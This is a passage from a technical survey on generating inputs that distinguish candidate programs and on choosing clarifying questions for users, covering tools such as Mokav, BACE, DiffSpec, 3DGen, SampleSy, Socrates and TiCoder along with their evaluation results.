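4. Otherwise it returns the results for one failed input to the model and requests more, for up to ten rounds of ten inputs.

In one pair, both versions print "TRIANGLE" for the numbers 4, 2, 1 and 3. Mokav produced the input 5, 2, 1 and 3, for which one version prints "SEGMENT" and the other prints "SIGMENT".

The main test used 1,535 pairs of programs from a programming competition site, each pairing a person's last wrong answer to a problem with their first accepted one. With GPT-3.5, Mokav found a distinguishing input for 81.7% of the pairs, 58.9% of them in the first round. Pynguin, a conventional test generator for Python, succeeded on 4.9%, and a simpler prompting method on 37.3%. The comparison favours Mokav, since each of the other tools received only one of the two programs. With GPT-4o, Mokav reached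 85.5%.

The experiments suggest that Mokav's success depends more on the example input than on the recorded execution values, although the tool is described as "execution-driven". When the researchers removed the example and everything derived from it, the success rate fell to 26.3%, mainly because the model no longer had a guide to what a valid input looked like. When they kept the example but removed the execution results, the rate fell only to 79.4%. The complete tool's rate ranged from 80.1% to 81.7% over five runs, so the effect of removing the execution results was barely larger than the variation between runs.

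The pair with the extra slash was one of 178 that no configuration solved. Etemadi and colleagues found that most of these pairs required precise arithmetic. The study used models from 2024, so this result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

A model can avoid much of that arithmetic by writing a program that generates inputs. *BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) uses this approach in a system that develops many candidate programs and tests together. When two candidates pass and fail the same tests, the system gives the model both programs and the tests they pass, and the model writes a script that generates random inputs likely to separate them. For the slash pair, a script that tries large odd values of n with k = 1 would be enough. The model can write this script without working out where rounding begins, as long as it recognizes that size might matter.

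| Search | Finds the valid difference if | Misses it if |
|---|---|---|
| Random generation | k stays small while n is huge | both numbers are small, or both are uniform over a huge range |
| Type-aware mutation | a seed already has a huge n and a small k | all the seeds are small |
| Symbolic execution | the tool models rounding | the tool treats the quotient as exact |
| Model-written generator | the model suspects that large numbers matter | the script tries only ordinary values |

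### What BACE does with the two outputs

BACE has no person to say which output is right, so it stores the input as two tests, one with each candidate's output. At most one of these tests can be correct if the specification allows only one answer, and both may be wrong.

The system then estimates how likely each test is to be valid. The tests generated at the outset start with a belief of 0.2, and a test derived from earlier ones takes the lowest of their beliefs. Suppose that a program passes a test, and let $b$ be the current belief that this program is correct. The log-odds of the test being valid then change by

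$$\Delta_{\text{pass}}=\ln\frac{b+\beta(1-b)}{\alpha b+\gamma(1-b)},$$

multiplied by a learning rate of at most 1. Here $\alpha$ is the chance that a correct program passes an invalid test, $\beta$ the chance that a wrong program passes a valid one, and $\gamma$ the chance that a wrong program passes an invalid one. Silva and Perera set these to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25. Suppose that the learning rate is 1 and that belief in each of the two rival tests stands at 0.2. If a program with $b=0.9$ passes one of them, belief in that test rises to about 0.67. A similar formula for failures reduces belief in the other test to about 0.02. A few input-output examples from the problem statement act as fixed points, and the system heavily penalizes any program that fails them.

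On 80 recent competition problems, BACE solved 72.5% with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b, compared with 67.5% for the best rival system and 57.5% for a single direct request to the model. It is unclear how much the distinguishing inputs contributed. On the 37 hard problems, letting the tests evolve raised the score from 44.1% to 49.6%, but this step also included other new tests, and the scores varied by more than five points between runs.

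The procedure has a more basic limit when the request is ambiguous, because it uses the programs' own outputs to determine which output is correct. If most of the programs share an interpretation that the request's author did not want, the procedure will choose the test that fits that interpretation. The examples in the problem statement prevent this only when they cover the ambiguous point.

### Why an unsuccessful search does not prove equivalence

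If two programs differ on a share $p$ of the inputs that a random generator produces, the chance that $N$ independent trials all miss the difference is

$$(1-p)^N.$$

If two programs differ on one input in a million, a million random trials will miss the difference about 37% of the time. The worst student program in the 1986 experiment failed on nearly 1% of inputs, yet a program with that failure rate still has about a 14% chance of passing 200 random tests.

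If a million trials find no difference, we can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about three in a million. But $p$ depends on how the inputs are generated. For the slash pair with both numbers uniform up to $10^{18}$, this bound is correct but doesn't reveal that the functions disagree on half of all inputs with $k = 1$. Better search methods are less likely to miss a difference, but their failed searches have the same limitation. A failed search by a language model doesn't even provide a meaningful $p$, because nobody knows which inputs the model would never propose.

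A proof that two programs are equivalent must cover every input. Symbolic execution can provide such a proof if the programs have finitely many paths and their operations are modelled accurately. For most other code, we can conclude only that the programs agreed on the tested inputs.

### Tests from written standards: DiffSpec

Long technical standards usually have several implementations, so they are a natural place to look for disagreements. *DIFFSPEC* (Rao, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn two such standards into tests. One covers eBPF, a system for running small programs inside an operating system's kernel, and the other covers WebAssembly, a portable code format first designed for web browsers.

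For each instruction in the standard, DiffSpec extracts the rules that apply to it and the matching source code from two implementations. The model lists the differences between the two pieces of code. It then uses those differences and categories of past bugs to describe possible tests, and writes the tests. DiffSpec runs each test on every implementation and keeps the tests whose results differ between implementations.

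For eBPF, DiffSpec produced 1,901 differentiating tests across three implementations. A random generator that used the instruction format ran 200,000 tests in the same time, about twelve hours, and found four. The random programs were far more varied than the model's, so variety alone finds few differences. Prompts with only the standard and existing tests gave fewer than 40 differentiating tests. Adding past bugs raised the number to 271, adding code differences instead raised it to 200, and adding both gave all 1,901. Part of that last increase probably comes from running more tests, since DiffSpec writes a new batch for every combination of a bug category and a code difference.

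One of the tests loads a value from a block of memory that contains only zeros. Two implementations returned 0, but the Linux one returned ffff8b09dc604100, which Rao and colleagues traced to a leak of kernel memory. Another test puts 5 in a register and jumps if that register has any set bit in common with itself, which it does. The expected result was 1. One implementation returned 0, another returned a large meaningless number, and the third stopped with an error.

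Differentiating tests far outnumber the problems behind them. Rao and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 eBPF tests and found four bugs, all of which the maintainers confirmed. For WebAssembly, 299 differentiating tests revealed two bugs, both since fixed. Some of the other differences were expected. For example, the random generator found 74 WebAssembly differences, all because one implementation limits the size of memory and tables while the reference implementation does not. It therefore helps to group disagreements by cause before asking a person about them.

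### Rival formats and a solver: 3DGen

*3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) addresses a setting where a solver can do the search. Internet standards describe the layout of network packets in prose and diagrams. 3DGen uses GPT-4 to translate such a document into 3D, a small language for describing data formats. Another tool then generates verified C code from the 3D program. A 3D program accepts or rejects a sequence of bytes, and the language is restricted enough that the researchers could convert its programs into formulas, much as the 2010 synthesizer did with its components.

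Given two candidates $A$ and $B$, the solver looks for a packet that one accepts and the other rejects:

$$\exists x:\; A(x)=\text{accept}\;\wedge\;B(x)=\text{reject}.$$

It then repeats the query with $A$ and $B$ swapped. If it proves that no such packet exists in either direction, the candidates are equivalent for packets of every length. A solver can also run out of time without reaching an answer, but this rarely happened.

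The team tried 20 network formats, with five attempts at each. For eight formats, more than one candidate passed all the available tests, and in seven of those eight the solver found that the candidates were not all equivalent. The IPv4 packet header, for example, has a three-bit flags field that can hold any value from 0 to 7. One candidate accepted only 0, 1 and 2, as the standard requires, and the other accepted any value. Both passed because no test contained a forbidden value. A packet with the value 5 tells them apart. For ARP, another network protocol, one candidate wrongly allowed extra data at the end of the packet.

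The researchers used Wireshark, a network analysis tool, to label packets as valid or invalid, but it was an unreliable oracle. At first, no candidate passed the tests for 11 of the 20 formats, and most of the disagreements came from rules in the documents that Wireshark doesn't enforce. After two of the researchers corrected the labels by hand, 3DGen had a passing candidate for all 20 formats.

Seven formats also had versions written by human experts. For two of them, the solver proved the generated version equivalent to the expert's. For three others, the expert's version was wrong, and the maintainers accepted corrections. For the remaining two, the generated version lacked rules that the expert had included. A packet that separates two versions is useful, but someone still has to consult the document to see which version is wrong.

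### What a disagreement can mean

A disagreement has five common explanations, and only one of them is an ambiguity.

| Explanation | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The input breaks the precondition | n = −1 in the slash pair | Compare the input with the stated requirements |
| Numerical noise | A sum just above or exactly at 0.6 | Use more precision, or move the input away from the threshold |
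| The specification allows both results | Different memory limits in WebAssembly tools | Look for a passage that leaves the choice open |
| One program has a bug | "SIGMENT" for "SEGMENT" | Find a requirement that one output breaks under every reasonable interpretation |
| The specification is ambiguous | Different angle calculations in the launch program | Show that each output follows from a reasonable interpretation, and that the author wants only one |

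The precondition is worth checking first, since this takes no judgement about the outputs. The result depends on the wording of the request. The request for the slash pair covers positive numbers, so n = −1 is irrelevant. If it had just said "numbers", the same input would be a good reason to ask the author whether negative values can occur and what should happen to them.

A disagreement caused by rounding can still be a bug. The slash pair differs at $2^{53}+1$ because of rounding, but the request has an exact answer there and the integer version returns it, so the float version is wrong. In the 1986 experiment, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The cosine hardly changes near zero, so angles of 0 and 0.001 radians have cosines that differ by only 0.0000005, and a tolerance of a millionth hides the difference. Knight and Leveson counted this as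 a fault in the programs. A disagreement should be called noise only if the specification tolerates small errors and the disagreement disappears once the input is safely away from a threshold.

To tell a bug from an ambiguity, someone has to check whether the text can support each output. In the circle example, it supports only one. Three points either fit inside a circle of radius 2 or they don't, and programs that return the wrong answer have a bug, however many agents wrote them. A sentence in the standard for RTP, a protocol for sending audio and video, is less clear: "The version defined by this specification is two (2)." 3DGen's candidates rejected packets with any other version number, while Wireshark accepted them. The sentence could be a rule for every packet or only a statement of which version the document describes. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that it doesn't impose a strong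 requirement, although they chose the strict interpretation when they corrected the labels.

Ambiguity and permitted freedom are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases each output is compatible with the text. Unlike some formal standards, an ordinary request rarely specifies that implementers can choose, so its author has to say whether both outputs are acceptable. If they are, a later test should accept either one and check the properties that matter.

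## Choosing which question to ask: interactive program synthesis

A search may find thousands of distinguishing inputs, but a person will answer only a few questions. Which input to ask about matters because one answer can eliminate a single candidate or nearly all of them. Much of the research on choosing these questions comes from *programming by example*, where a user gives a few inputs with their outputs and a tool infers a program that fits them.

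A familiar example is FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel 2013. If a user types the surname next to one or two full names, Excel fills in the rest of the column. Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015) report in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* that up to $10^{30}$ programs can fit the user's examples. FlashFill ranks the programs and uses the top one. If the ranking is wrong, most of the column may still look right, so the mistakes are easy to miss. John Walkenbach, who writes Excel textbooks, warned that FlashFill "can also lead to lots of bad data".

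### Asking about the user's own data

Mayer and colleagues tested two remedies in FlashProg, a tool that extracts data from text files. The user highlights a few pieces of text, and FlashProg infers a program that highlights the rest. With *program navigation*, the user reads the inferred program in English and can swap parts of it for alternatives. With *conversational clarification*, the tool asks the user about places in the file where programs that fit the examples would highlight different text.

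To find such a place, FlashProg makes ten variants of the top-ranked program by replacing parts of it with alternatives. It runs them all on the file and looks for the first difference between the top program's output and a variant's. In one case, a user wants the individual authors from a bibliography, and one program extracts "D. Richards" where another extracts "C. D. Richards". The user picks one, or "nothing" if neither is right. FlashProg adds the choice as a new example and infers its programs again. In the user study, nobody needed more than five rounds for a single field.

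The study had 29 participants, whose programming experience ranged from none to almost 20 years. Each worked on three files: a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a log from a biology experiment. They used the basic interface for one file, program navigation for another and conversational clarification for the third, and the pairing varied between participants. The researchers had picked out in advance 31 places in the files that needed attention, and they counted the errors at those places.

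Participants made fewer errors with clarification than with the basic interface (p = 0.01). Mayer and colleagues also call the improvement from navigation significant, but its p-value of 0.06 misses the usual threshold. Neither feature detectably changed completion time. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated the usefulness of clarification at 5.4 and of navigation at 4.2. Almost all of them (27) used clarification when they had it, but only 13 used navigation, probably because navigation helps only after the user has noticed a mistake, while a clarifying question shows where one might be.

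Clarification also seemed to make people more confident in the result for the current file (p = 0.07), but not in running the same program on other files, which is reasonable because the questions covered only the current file. More than 50 other people started the study but dropped out, so those who finished may have been unusually patient.

### How much one answer is worth

FlashProg asks about the first disagreement it finds. To do better, a tool needs a way to compare questions.

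Suppose a user wants to extract one character from each eight-character product code. The first example is 11111111 with the output 1, which leaves eight candidate programs, one for each character position. Assume they are equally likely. The user's file contains three other codes.

| Code | Candidates for each output | Largest group | Information if the user supplies the output | Information if the user confirms or rejects one output |
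|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11112222 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 11111112 | 7 and 1 | 7 | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 11122233 | 3, 3 and 2 | 3 | 1.56 bits | at most 0.95 bits |

One rule is to prepare for the worst answer. Let $C_{q,a}$ be the set of remaining candidates that return $a$ on input $q$, and let $w$ be the total probability of a set. The rule chooses

$$q^* = \arg\min_q \max_a \; w(C_{q,a}).$$

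Ji, Liang and colleagues (2020) call this *minimax branch* in *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis*. When the candidates are equally likely, it minimizes the size of the largest group. Here it picks 11122233, because no answer leaves more than three candidates.

The other rule maximizes the information that the user's answer is expected to provide. *Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If the possibilities have probabilities $p_i$, their entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, so eight equally likely candidates have an entropy of 3 bits. The expected information from a question is the average drop in this number. Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, use a standard identity to simplify the calculation. If $P$ is the intended program and $A_q$ is its output on $q$, then

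$$H(P) - \sum_a \Pr(A_q=a)\,H(P \mid A_q=a) \;=\; H(A_q).$$

The identity holds because a deterministic program has only one output for each input, so the answer is uncertain only because the user's intended program is. A tool therefore only has to check how the candidates split by output. For 11112222, either answer leaves four candidates, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. For 11111112, the answer will probably be 1, which rules out only one candidate.

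The form of the answer can change which question is best. Suppose the tool shows the code 11122233 with the output 1 and the user can only say whether that is right. "Yes" leaves three candidates and "no" leaves five, so the answer gives 0.95 bits of information. Proposing the output 3 would give 0.81 bits. The code 11112222 still gives a full bit, so it is the better question here, although it was worse when the user supplied the output. This matters for approve-or-reject tools such as TiCoder, which ranks its tests by how well they split the candidates.

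With yes-or-no answers the two rules always agree, because the most even split both minimizes the largest group and maximizes entropy. They can conflict when there are more possible answers. The code 11111234 splits the candidates into groups of 5, 1, 1 and 1. It provides 1.55 bits, more than 11112222, but its worst answer leaves five candidates instead of four. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* compared the worst-case rule with random choice and with a rule that maximizes the expected number of eliminated programs. The worst-case rule gave the best trade-off between number of rounds and computing time, which surprised the researchers because the expected-value rule used extra information about which answers were likely.

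Probabilities can also completely change which input is best. If the thousand candidates "x > 0", "x > 1", up to "x > 999" are equally likely, the best input is 500, which splits them in half. But the best input is 1 if "x > 0" alone has a probability slightly above one half, because 1 separates it from all the others.

### The fewest questions that can be enough

If each question has at most $r$ possible answers, then $k$ questions can produce at most $r^k$ different sequences of answers. To tell $N$ behaviours apart, each of them needs a sequence of its own, so the number of questions in the worst case is at least

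$$k \ge \log_r N.$$

The same limit applies to the expected number of questions, which is at least $H / \log_2 r$ if the candidates have entropy $H$. Eight equally likely candidates need at least three yes-or-no questions. When the user supplies the output instead, one question may be enough. The code 12345678 has a different character in each position, so the user's answer provides 3 bits and identifies the program.

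A tool may be unable to reach the bound with the available inputs. If the user answers 1 for the code 11122233, the first three positions remain possible, and they contain the same character in every code in the file, so no further question about the file can separate them. That is harmless if the user only wants to process this file, but the three programs will disagree on a code like 12345678.

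Both selection rules are also *greedy*, meaning that they look only one question ahead. Planning the whole series of questions would be better, but Ji and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard. Greedy choice does have a guarantee. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) cites a 2004 theorem by Sanjoy Dasgupta, according to which greedy information-seeking over a finite set of candidates needs on average at most

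$$4\ln\frac{1}{p_{\min}}$$

times as many questions as the best plan, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of any candidate at the start. For eight equally likely candidates the factor is about 8.3. This says nothing useful, since seven questions are always enough for eight candidates. The theorem is more informative for large sets, because the factor grows only with the logarithm of their size.

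### Sampling in place of enumeration

To apply either rule exactly, a tool would have to run every candidate on every input. Ji and colleagues show that this becomes impossible even in a small example. Each program in their example takes two integers, $x$ and $y$. It either returns 0, $x$ or $y$, or makes one comparison between these and returns $x$ or $y$ depending on the result. The programs have only nine different behaviours, which include returning the smaller or the larger of the two numbers. The input (0,1) can leave six of these possible, while (−1,1) never leaves more than four. But if the integers have 32 bits, the tool would have to check $9 \times 2^{96}$ combinations of program, input and output.

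Their tool, SampleSy, applies the minimax rule to a small random sample of the programs that fit the answers so far.

1. It draws the sample in a way that makes any particular short program more likely than any particular long one.
2. For a given limit $t$, it queries a solver for an input on which no more than about $t$ of the sampled programs give the same output. It adjusts $t$ to find the smallest limit that works.
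3. It asks the user about that input and discards the programs that the answer contradicts.

A separate check uses the same kind of query as the 2010 synthesizer to test whether all the remaining programs are equivalent, and the session ends once they are. An unlucky sample can therefore lead to a poor question but not to a wrong program. SampleSy draws new samples while the user is thinking, which keeps its response time under two seconds.

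SampleSy was tested on 16 tasks from repairs of Java programs and 150 spreadsheet tasks with text, using a simulated user who always answered correctly. The baseline asked about a random distinguishing input. On the repair tasks, the baseline needed 13.0 questions on average and SampleSy needed 7.4. On the text tasks, the baseline needed 4.1 and SampleSy needed 3.5. The benefit was much larger on hard tasks. On the hardest 30% of the repair tasks, the baseline needed more than twice as many questions as SampleSy.

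With samples of 20 programs instead of 5,000, SampleSy needed only 3.6% more questions on the repair tasks and 0.5% more on the text tasks. The assumed probabilities mattered more. When SampleSy treated all programs as equally likely, the average number of questions on the repair tasks rose from 7.4 to 9.9.

The text tasks had about $4 \times 10^{25}$ possible programs on average. Identifying one would take 85 bits if they all behaved differently and were equally likely. But 3.5 questions were enough, partly because the tool only had to distinguish programs on the inputs in each task, about 46 on average, and a huge number of programs agree on all of these. Each answer is also a whole string, which can carry far more than one bit.

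A user may accept some risk of a wrong program in exchange for fewer questions. EpsSy, a variant of SampleSy, picks one candidate program and looks for inputs on which at least half of the sampled programs give a different output from the candidate. The session ends when the candidate has matched the user's answers to five such questions, or when nearly all the sampled programs are equivalent. EpsSy reduced the averages to 6.5 and 2.9 questions, but returned a wrong program in 0.6% of runs.

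Tiwari and colleagues independently studied the same problem on 791 text tasks, using the information rule. They wanted to avoid both stopping too early, which forces the user to find the remaining errors, and asking questions whose answers only confirm the current program. In the baseline, a simulated user looked through the data and corrected the first wrong output, which happened 4,840 times. The version that asked the fewest unnecessary questions groups inputs by the form of their output and considers only a few from each group. It stopped too early 193 times and asked 276 confirming questions. It solved 690 tasks within three rounds, while the baseline solved 109.

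Confirmations can rule out rival programs, although counting them as unnecessary makes sense from the user's side, since nothing seems to change. For example, if the current program takes the first character and the user confirms the output 1 for 11122233, this eliminates five rivals.

### Candidates written by a language model

A request in ordinary language doesn't come with a library or grammar that defines the possible programs. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) instead sample candidate solutions from a language model, which also proposes several questions. The method works out the answer each sample implies for each question, treats all the samples as equally likely, and asks the user the question whose answers have the highest entropy. The rationale is that models are better at writing solutions than at judging which question would separate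 them.

They first tried it on a ten-question version of Twenty Questions, where the model had to guess an animal. After the last question, the model ranked ten animals by likelihood. The score was 10 if the right animal came first and 0 if it wasn't on the list.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes one question | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Model writes five and picks one | 5.1 | 6.6 |
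| Highest entropy, equal probabilities | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Highest entropy, the model's own probabilities | 4.1 | 6.0 |

The entropy rule helped the weaker model a lot, but with GPT-4o-mini it did barely better than letting the model pick from its own five questions. Using the model's own probabilities made the results worse, which Kobalczyk and colleagues attribute to the model's bias towards certain answers. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* still uses a language model to supply the starting probabilities and derives guarantees on the number of questions and on correctness from them, though such probabilities are useful only if they reflect what users want.

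The second experiment used 48 coding problems from HumanEval and 47 from APPS, a harder set that includes competition problems. For each question, the user either confirmed or rejected a complete test, or supplied the output for a given input. The benchmark's reference program stood in for the user. After four questions, the researchers measured the percentage of newly generated programs that passed the hidden tests. In the baseline, the model wrote each question directly.

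| Benchmark and model | Before any questions | Confirm or reject: baseline | Confirm or reject: entropy | Supply output: baseline | Supply output: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5 | 44–47 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini | 70–71 | 79.6 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| APPS, GPT-3.5 | 31–33 | 62.4 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 77.3 |
| APPS, GPT-4o-mini | 35–36 | 62.9 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 87.2 |

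Kobalczyk and colleagues' observation that the advantage of the entropy rule shrinks as models improve holds on HumanEval but not on APPS, where the advantage was larger for GPT-4o-mini than for GPT-3.5. Both models are now old, so we can infer little about current models from either pattern. Supplying the output was clearly more informative on APPS, as the theory predicts, but on HumanEval the two kinds of question ended up almost equally informative for these models.

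Not all of the improvement can be credited to resolving ambiguity. The researchers excluded problems that the models already solved almost every time, but a model can also fail a problem that is clearly stated. Each answer also became a test that later programs had to pass, which rejects programs with ordinary bugs as well as those that follow an unwanted interpretation. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the extra examples can help even when the request is clear. Their method has no rule for deciding whether a request is ambiguous or when to stop asking questions.

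### Multiple-choice questions about behaviour

All these methods assume that the user can give the right output for the chosen input. Barnaby and colleagues object that this is often hard. Suppose Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. In her first example, she is the only smiling person, the only blonde and the leftmost person, so programs that spare smiling people, blondes or the leftmost person also fit. The most informative photo may be a crowd scene with many different faces, which is tedious to label and easy to get wrong. Barnaby and colleagues also object that many tools ask only about a fixed set of inputs, so these tools can't distinguish programs that differ only on other inputs.

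Their tool, Socrates, describes an imaginary photo instead. Alice is blonde and smiling but not leftmost, person X is smiling and leftmost but not blonde, and person Y is blonde but neither smiling nor leftmost. The options for who stays unblurred are only Alice, Alice and X, Alice and Y, or none of the above. The first is what Alice wants, the second leaves everyone who is smiling unblurred, and the third leaves everyone who is blonde unblurred. The program that looks for the leftmost person would leave only X unblurred, so its answer is "none of the above".

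Each option is a *Hoare triple*, a standard notation for what a program does:

$$\{\varphi\}\; P \;\{\psi\}$$

This means that if the input satisfies the precondition $\varphi$, the output of $P$ satisfies the postcondition $\psi$. All the options in a question have the same precondition but different postconditions. For instance, suppose three programs each add a column with the sum of the first two columns of a table. One keeps all the rows, another first removes rows with a negative number in the first column, and the third first removes rows with a zero in that column. Socrates's question is about a table with two rows and two columns whose first column contains −1 and 0. The options are that the result has two rows, one row starting with 0, or one row starting with −1. The second column can contain anything, so the answer covers a whole class of tables.

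A valid question must place every candidate under exactly one option. If $H$ is the set of candidates and $H_i$ the part that fits option $i$, the share that Socrates is sure to eliminate is

$$DP = 1 - \max_i \frac{|H_i|}{|H|}.$$

In the table example this is two thirds. Maximizing $DP$ applies the same minimax rule to described behaviours. To keep questions easy to read, Socrates also subtracts a penalty for the length of the conditions. Searching for the best combination of precondition and postconditions would take too long, so it works in stages.

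1. For each pair of candidates, it derives conditions that guarantee different outputs.
2. It combines these into one precondition that separates as many pairs as possible without becoming too long.
3. It groups together the candidates that behave alike under this precondition, and merges the groups into at most four clusters of roughly equal size.
4. For each cluster, it finds a short postcondition that is true of every program in the cluster and false of all the others.
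5. GPT-4o turns the result into an ordinary question.

The clustering loses some information, since a question with four options can provide at most 2 bits, but thirty options would be too many to read. Balance also matters. The number of rounds rose by 84% when Barnaby and colleagues assigned programs to clusters at random, and it doubled when they used any condition that separated two programs instead of looking for the best one.

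They tested Socrates on 157 tasks with tables, nested JSON data, and images. With an oracle that always answered correctly, it found the right program every time. SampleSy found it for 77.5% of the table and JSON tasks, and SmartLabel, the tool from *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, found it for 85.5% of the image tasks. In most of the failures, as with the product codes, the remaining programs agreed on every input in a fixed collection but differed on others.

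This result is stronger evidence against using fixed collections of inputs than against asking concrete questions. SampleSy can use a solver to search all possible inputs, as it did for the integers in the Java repairs, but nobody has a reliable way to do this for photos. The set of candidates contained the right program in every task, so the perfect score doesn't show what happens when the right program is missing.

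Socrates needed about as many rounds as the other systems on most tasks. The exception was the JSON tasks, where it took 5.6 rounds and SampleSy took 2.6, but SampleSy ended with the wrong program in more than a third of them.

### A concrete input or a described behaviour

Barnaby and colleagues also had 18 computer science students answer both kinds of question. The students read a description of each task and saw an example, so they knew what the program was supposed to do.

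| Task | Correct: multiple choice | Correct: supplying the output | Seconds: multiple choice | Seconds: supplying the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 | 98.8 |
| JSON | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 | 70.5 |
| Image editing | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48.2 | 55.9 |

The overall difference in accuracy is far too large to be chance, while the difference in time was significant only for tables, which people had to type out. A few percentage points of accuracy matter a lot because one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the right program. If errors are independent, someone who answers 88.5% of questions correctly gets four in a row right about 61% of the time, compared with 17% for someone who answers 64.1% correctly. So multiple choice is a big improvement, but even with Socrates a real session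 would often go wrong.

However, the study changed two things at once, and either could explain the improvement. The multiple-choice questions described a situation instead of showing a concrete input, and they let people choose an answer instead of producing one. FlashProg had already combined choice with concrete inputs, since its users only had to pick "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards". Testing a version of Socrates that showed a real table and the candidates' outputs would reveal how much the descriptions contribute, but Barnaby and colleagues did not do this.

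A description can settle many inputs at once, but it is written in ordinary language, so it can be ambiguous too. An option such as "keep one copy of each number" would leave open which copy to keep. Settling that would take another question, and a user might not notice the ambiguity. GPT-4o could also mistranslate a condition. Barnaby and colleagues consider this risk negligible because the conditions are simple, but the tool does not check the wording.

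For small inputs such as short lists, numbers or names, the evidence supports showing a concrete input with the candidates' outputs as options. The user can check each option directly, and the chosen input-output pair can become a test unchanged. For large inputs such as a crowd photo or a big nested file, a description is probably better, because people make many mistakes with concrete ones.

Either way, the options should include one for when no candidate program does what the user wants. In FlashProg, "nothing" counts as evidence against both suggestions, and the tool looks for new programs. In the photo example, "none of the above" stands for candidates that Socrates already has. A user who wanted something that no candidate does would also choose it, and Socrates would continue with only wrong programs.

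## Asking programmers to approve tests: TiCoder

TiCoder, a tool from Microsoft Research, uses these questions for ordinary Python code written by a language model. It shows the programmer a short test, made up of a function call and a proposed result, and the programmer says whether the test is right. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, and Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tried it with programmers in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*. A language model generates both the candidate programs and the test inputs, and TiCoder runs the candidates on the inputs to find which inputs distinguish the candidates.

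### A string with two underscores

Both papers use a task from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. The function `text_lowercase_underscore` should return true if a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The text doesn't say how many sequences there can be or whether the string can contain anything else, so at least three interpretations are reasonable.

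| Input | Exactly two sequences, nothing else | Two or more sequences, nothing else | Two sequences anywhere in the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa_bb | True | True | True |
| aa_bb_cc | False | True | True |
| 1aa_bb | False | False | True |

The benchmark's reference program follows the first interpretation. An author who intends that interpretation would answer that aa_bb_cc should give False, which rules out both of the others. If the author answered True, those two would remain, and 1aa_bb would separate them.

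Fakhoury and colleagues describe programs that accept aa_bb_cc as "subtly buggy". These programs don't do what the description's author intended, but the description allows them, and the 2022 paper calls it inherently ambiguous.

### From candidates to a question

TiCoder works as follows.

1. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and, separately, a set of tests. In the experiments it wrote 100 programs and 50 tests for each problem.
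2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and records the results.
3. It shows the programmer the test that splits the candidates most evenly.
4. The programmer answers "pass", "fail" or "undefined". "Undefined" is for inputs that break a precondition, such as −4 for a square-root function.
5. After "pass", TiCoder removes the candidates that fail the test. After "fail", it removes those that pass. After "undefined", it removes none.
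6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of tests.

The programmer receives the approved tests and the surviving candidates, ranked by how many of the generated tests they pass.

To choose a test $t$, TiCoder counts the remaining candidates that pass it, $G_t^+$, and those that fail it, $G_t^-$. The score is the smaller group divided by the larger:

$$s(t)=\frac{\min(|G_t^+|,\,|G_t^-|)}{\max(|G_t^+|,\,|G_t^-|)}$$

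If both groups are empty, the score is 0. A version of the papers' example has three candidates. Program A accepts two or more sequences and allows a capital at the start. Program B accepts two or more sequences in lowercase only. Program C accepts exactly two lowercase sequences, as the author wants.

| Proposed test | Pass | Fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aa_bb gives True | A | B, C | 1/2 |
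| aa_bb_cc gives True | A, B | C | 1/2 |
| aa_bb gives True | A, B, C | none | 0 |

The third test is correct but useless as a question. The first two have the same score, but the second is better because rejecting it eliminates both A and B, while rejecting the first eliminates only A. TiCoder can't determine this before the author answers. The example also shows a weakness in the final ranking. Before any answers, program A ranks first because it passes all three tests, even though two of them are wrong.

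The score leaves out candidates that crash, on the theory that a crash often means the input breaks a precondition. This can rank an uninformative test first. For an MBPP function called `zero_count`, the top-ranked test had an empty list as input and 0 as the proposed result. Of 80 candidates, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, so the score was 8/11, or 0.73. The reference program also crashes on an empty list, so the answer was "undefined" and the question eliminated no candidates. A test that 30 candidates passed and 50 failed would have scored lower, at 0.6, although either answer to it would eliminate at least 30 programs.

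The choice of test still matters. In the 2022 experiments, Lahiri and colleagues replaced the ranking of tests with a random choice. With random tests, the top program after five answers was correct on 71.9% of MBPP problems, down from 85.9%, and on 57.8% of HumanEval problems, down from 84.5%.

### Wrong tests and missing outputs

A model that writes a test has to predict the right output, and it often fails. *DeCon* (2025) examined tests that four language models wrote for HumanEval and found that over 62% of the assertions were incorrect. Showing the programmer a wrong test can still help, because rejecting it eliminates every candidate that passes it. TiCoder also makes copies of each test, replacing the proposed output in each copy with one that a candidate returns. If any candidate is right on that input, at least one copy is a correct test.

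In a second variant, a programmer who rejects a test also supplies the right output, so TiCoder can remove every candidate that returns anything else. For functions that return true or false, the two variants are equivalent, because rejecting one value means the other is right.

Approving or rejecting has the advantage of working even for tests without a single output to type in. For instance, a test of a stack might add an element and then check that removing the top element returns the same one.

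### A simulated programmer who never makes mistakes

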